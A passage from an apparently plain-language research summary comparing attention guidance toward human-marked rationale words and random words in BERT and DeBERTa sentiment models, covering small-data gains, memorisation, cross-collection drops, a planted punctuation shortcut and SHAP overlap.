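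| 1,472 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Guidance helped a lot when there were few training reviews, but random words helped nearly as much as human rationales. With all the reviews, neither made a difference. If we compared only the first two columns, the whole gain would seem to come from the human rationales.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that guidance acts as noise, which stops a model from memorising a small training set. To check this, they trained models on reviews with shuffled labels, which could only be learned by memorising. Unguided models soon began to memorise them, but guided ones did not, whether the guidance used human or random words. Guiding attention to spread evenly over all words gave no benefit in the main experiment. Some of the gain may also come from unstable baselines. With 500 film reviews, the unguided BERT's F1 on familiar reviews averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation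 of 0.16, so at least one of its three runs probably went badly.

Guidance could also lower scores on unfamiliar collections. DeBERTa trained on all the film reviews averaged 0.78 on the four unfamiliar collections without guidance, 0.65 when guided by human-marked words, and 0.64 when guided by random words. Its scores on familiar film reviews stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, so testing on those reviews alone would not have revealed the drop.

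Human-marked words had a clear advantage only when the researchers planted a strong cue. When they altered the punctuation in 75% of the training reviews, BERT's label F1 on unchanged reviews was 0.55 without guidance. It averaged 0.60 with guidance towards random words and 0.77 with guidance towards human-marked ones. Guidance towards human-marked words evidently taught BERT to use real evidence when the planted cue was absent. But when the punctuation contradicted the words, BERT still followed the punctuation and got almost every label wrong.

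DeBERTa resisted the cue better. At the same 75%, its F1 on reviews with swapped marks was 0.05 without guidance. One way of calculating the mismatch raised this to 0.37 with human words and 0.20 with random words. Another raised it to 0.45 and 0.31, but lowered F1 on unchanged reviews from 0.88 to 0.69 and 0.73, respectively. A larger λ also made human words more effective against the cue.

SHAP overlap barely reflected these improvements. In the most successful version for BERT, human words raised the label score on unchanged reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while SHAP overlap rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Attention overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.69, but this was expected because the attention had been trained to match the human marks.
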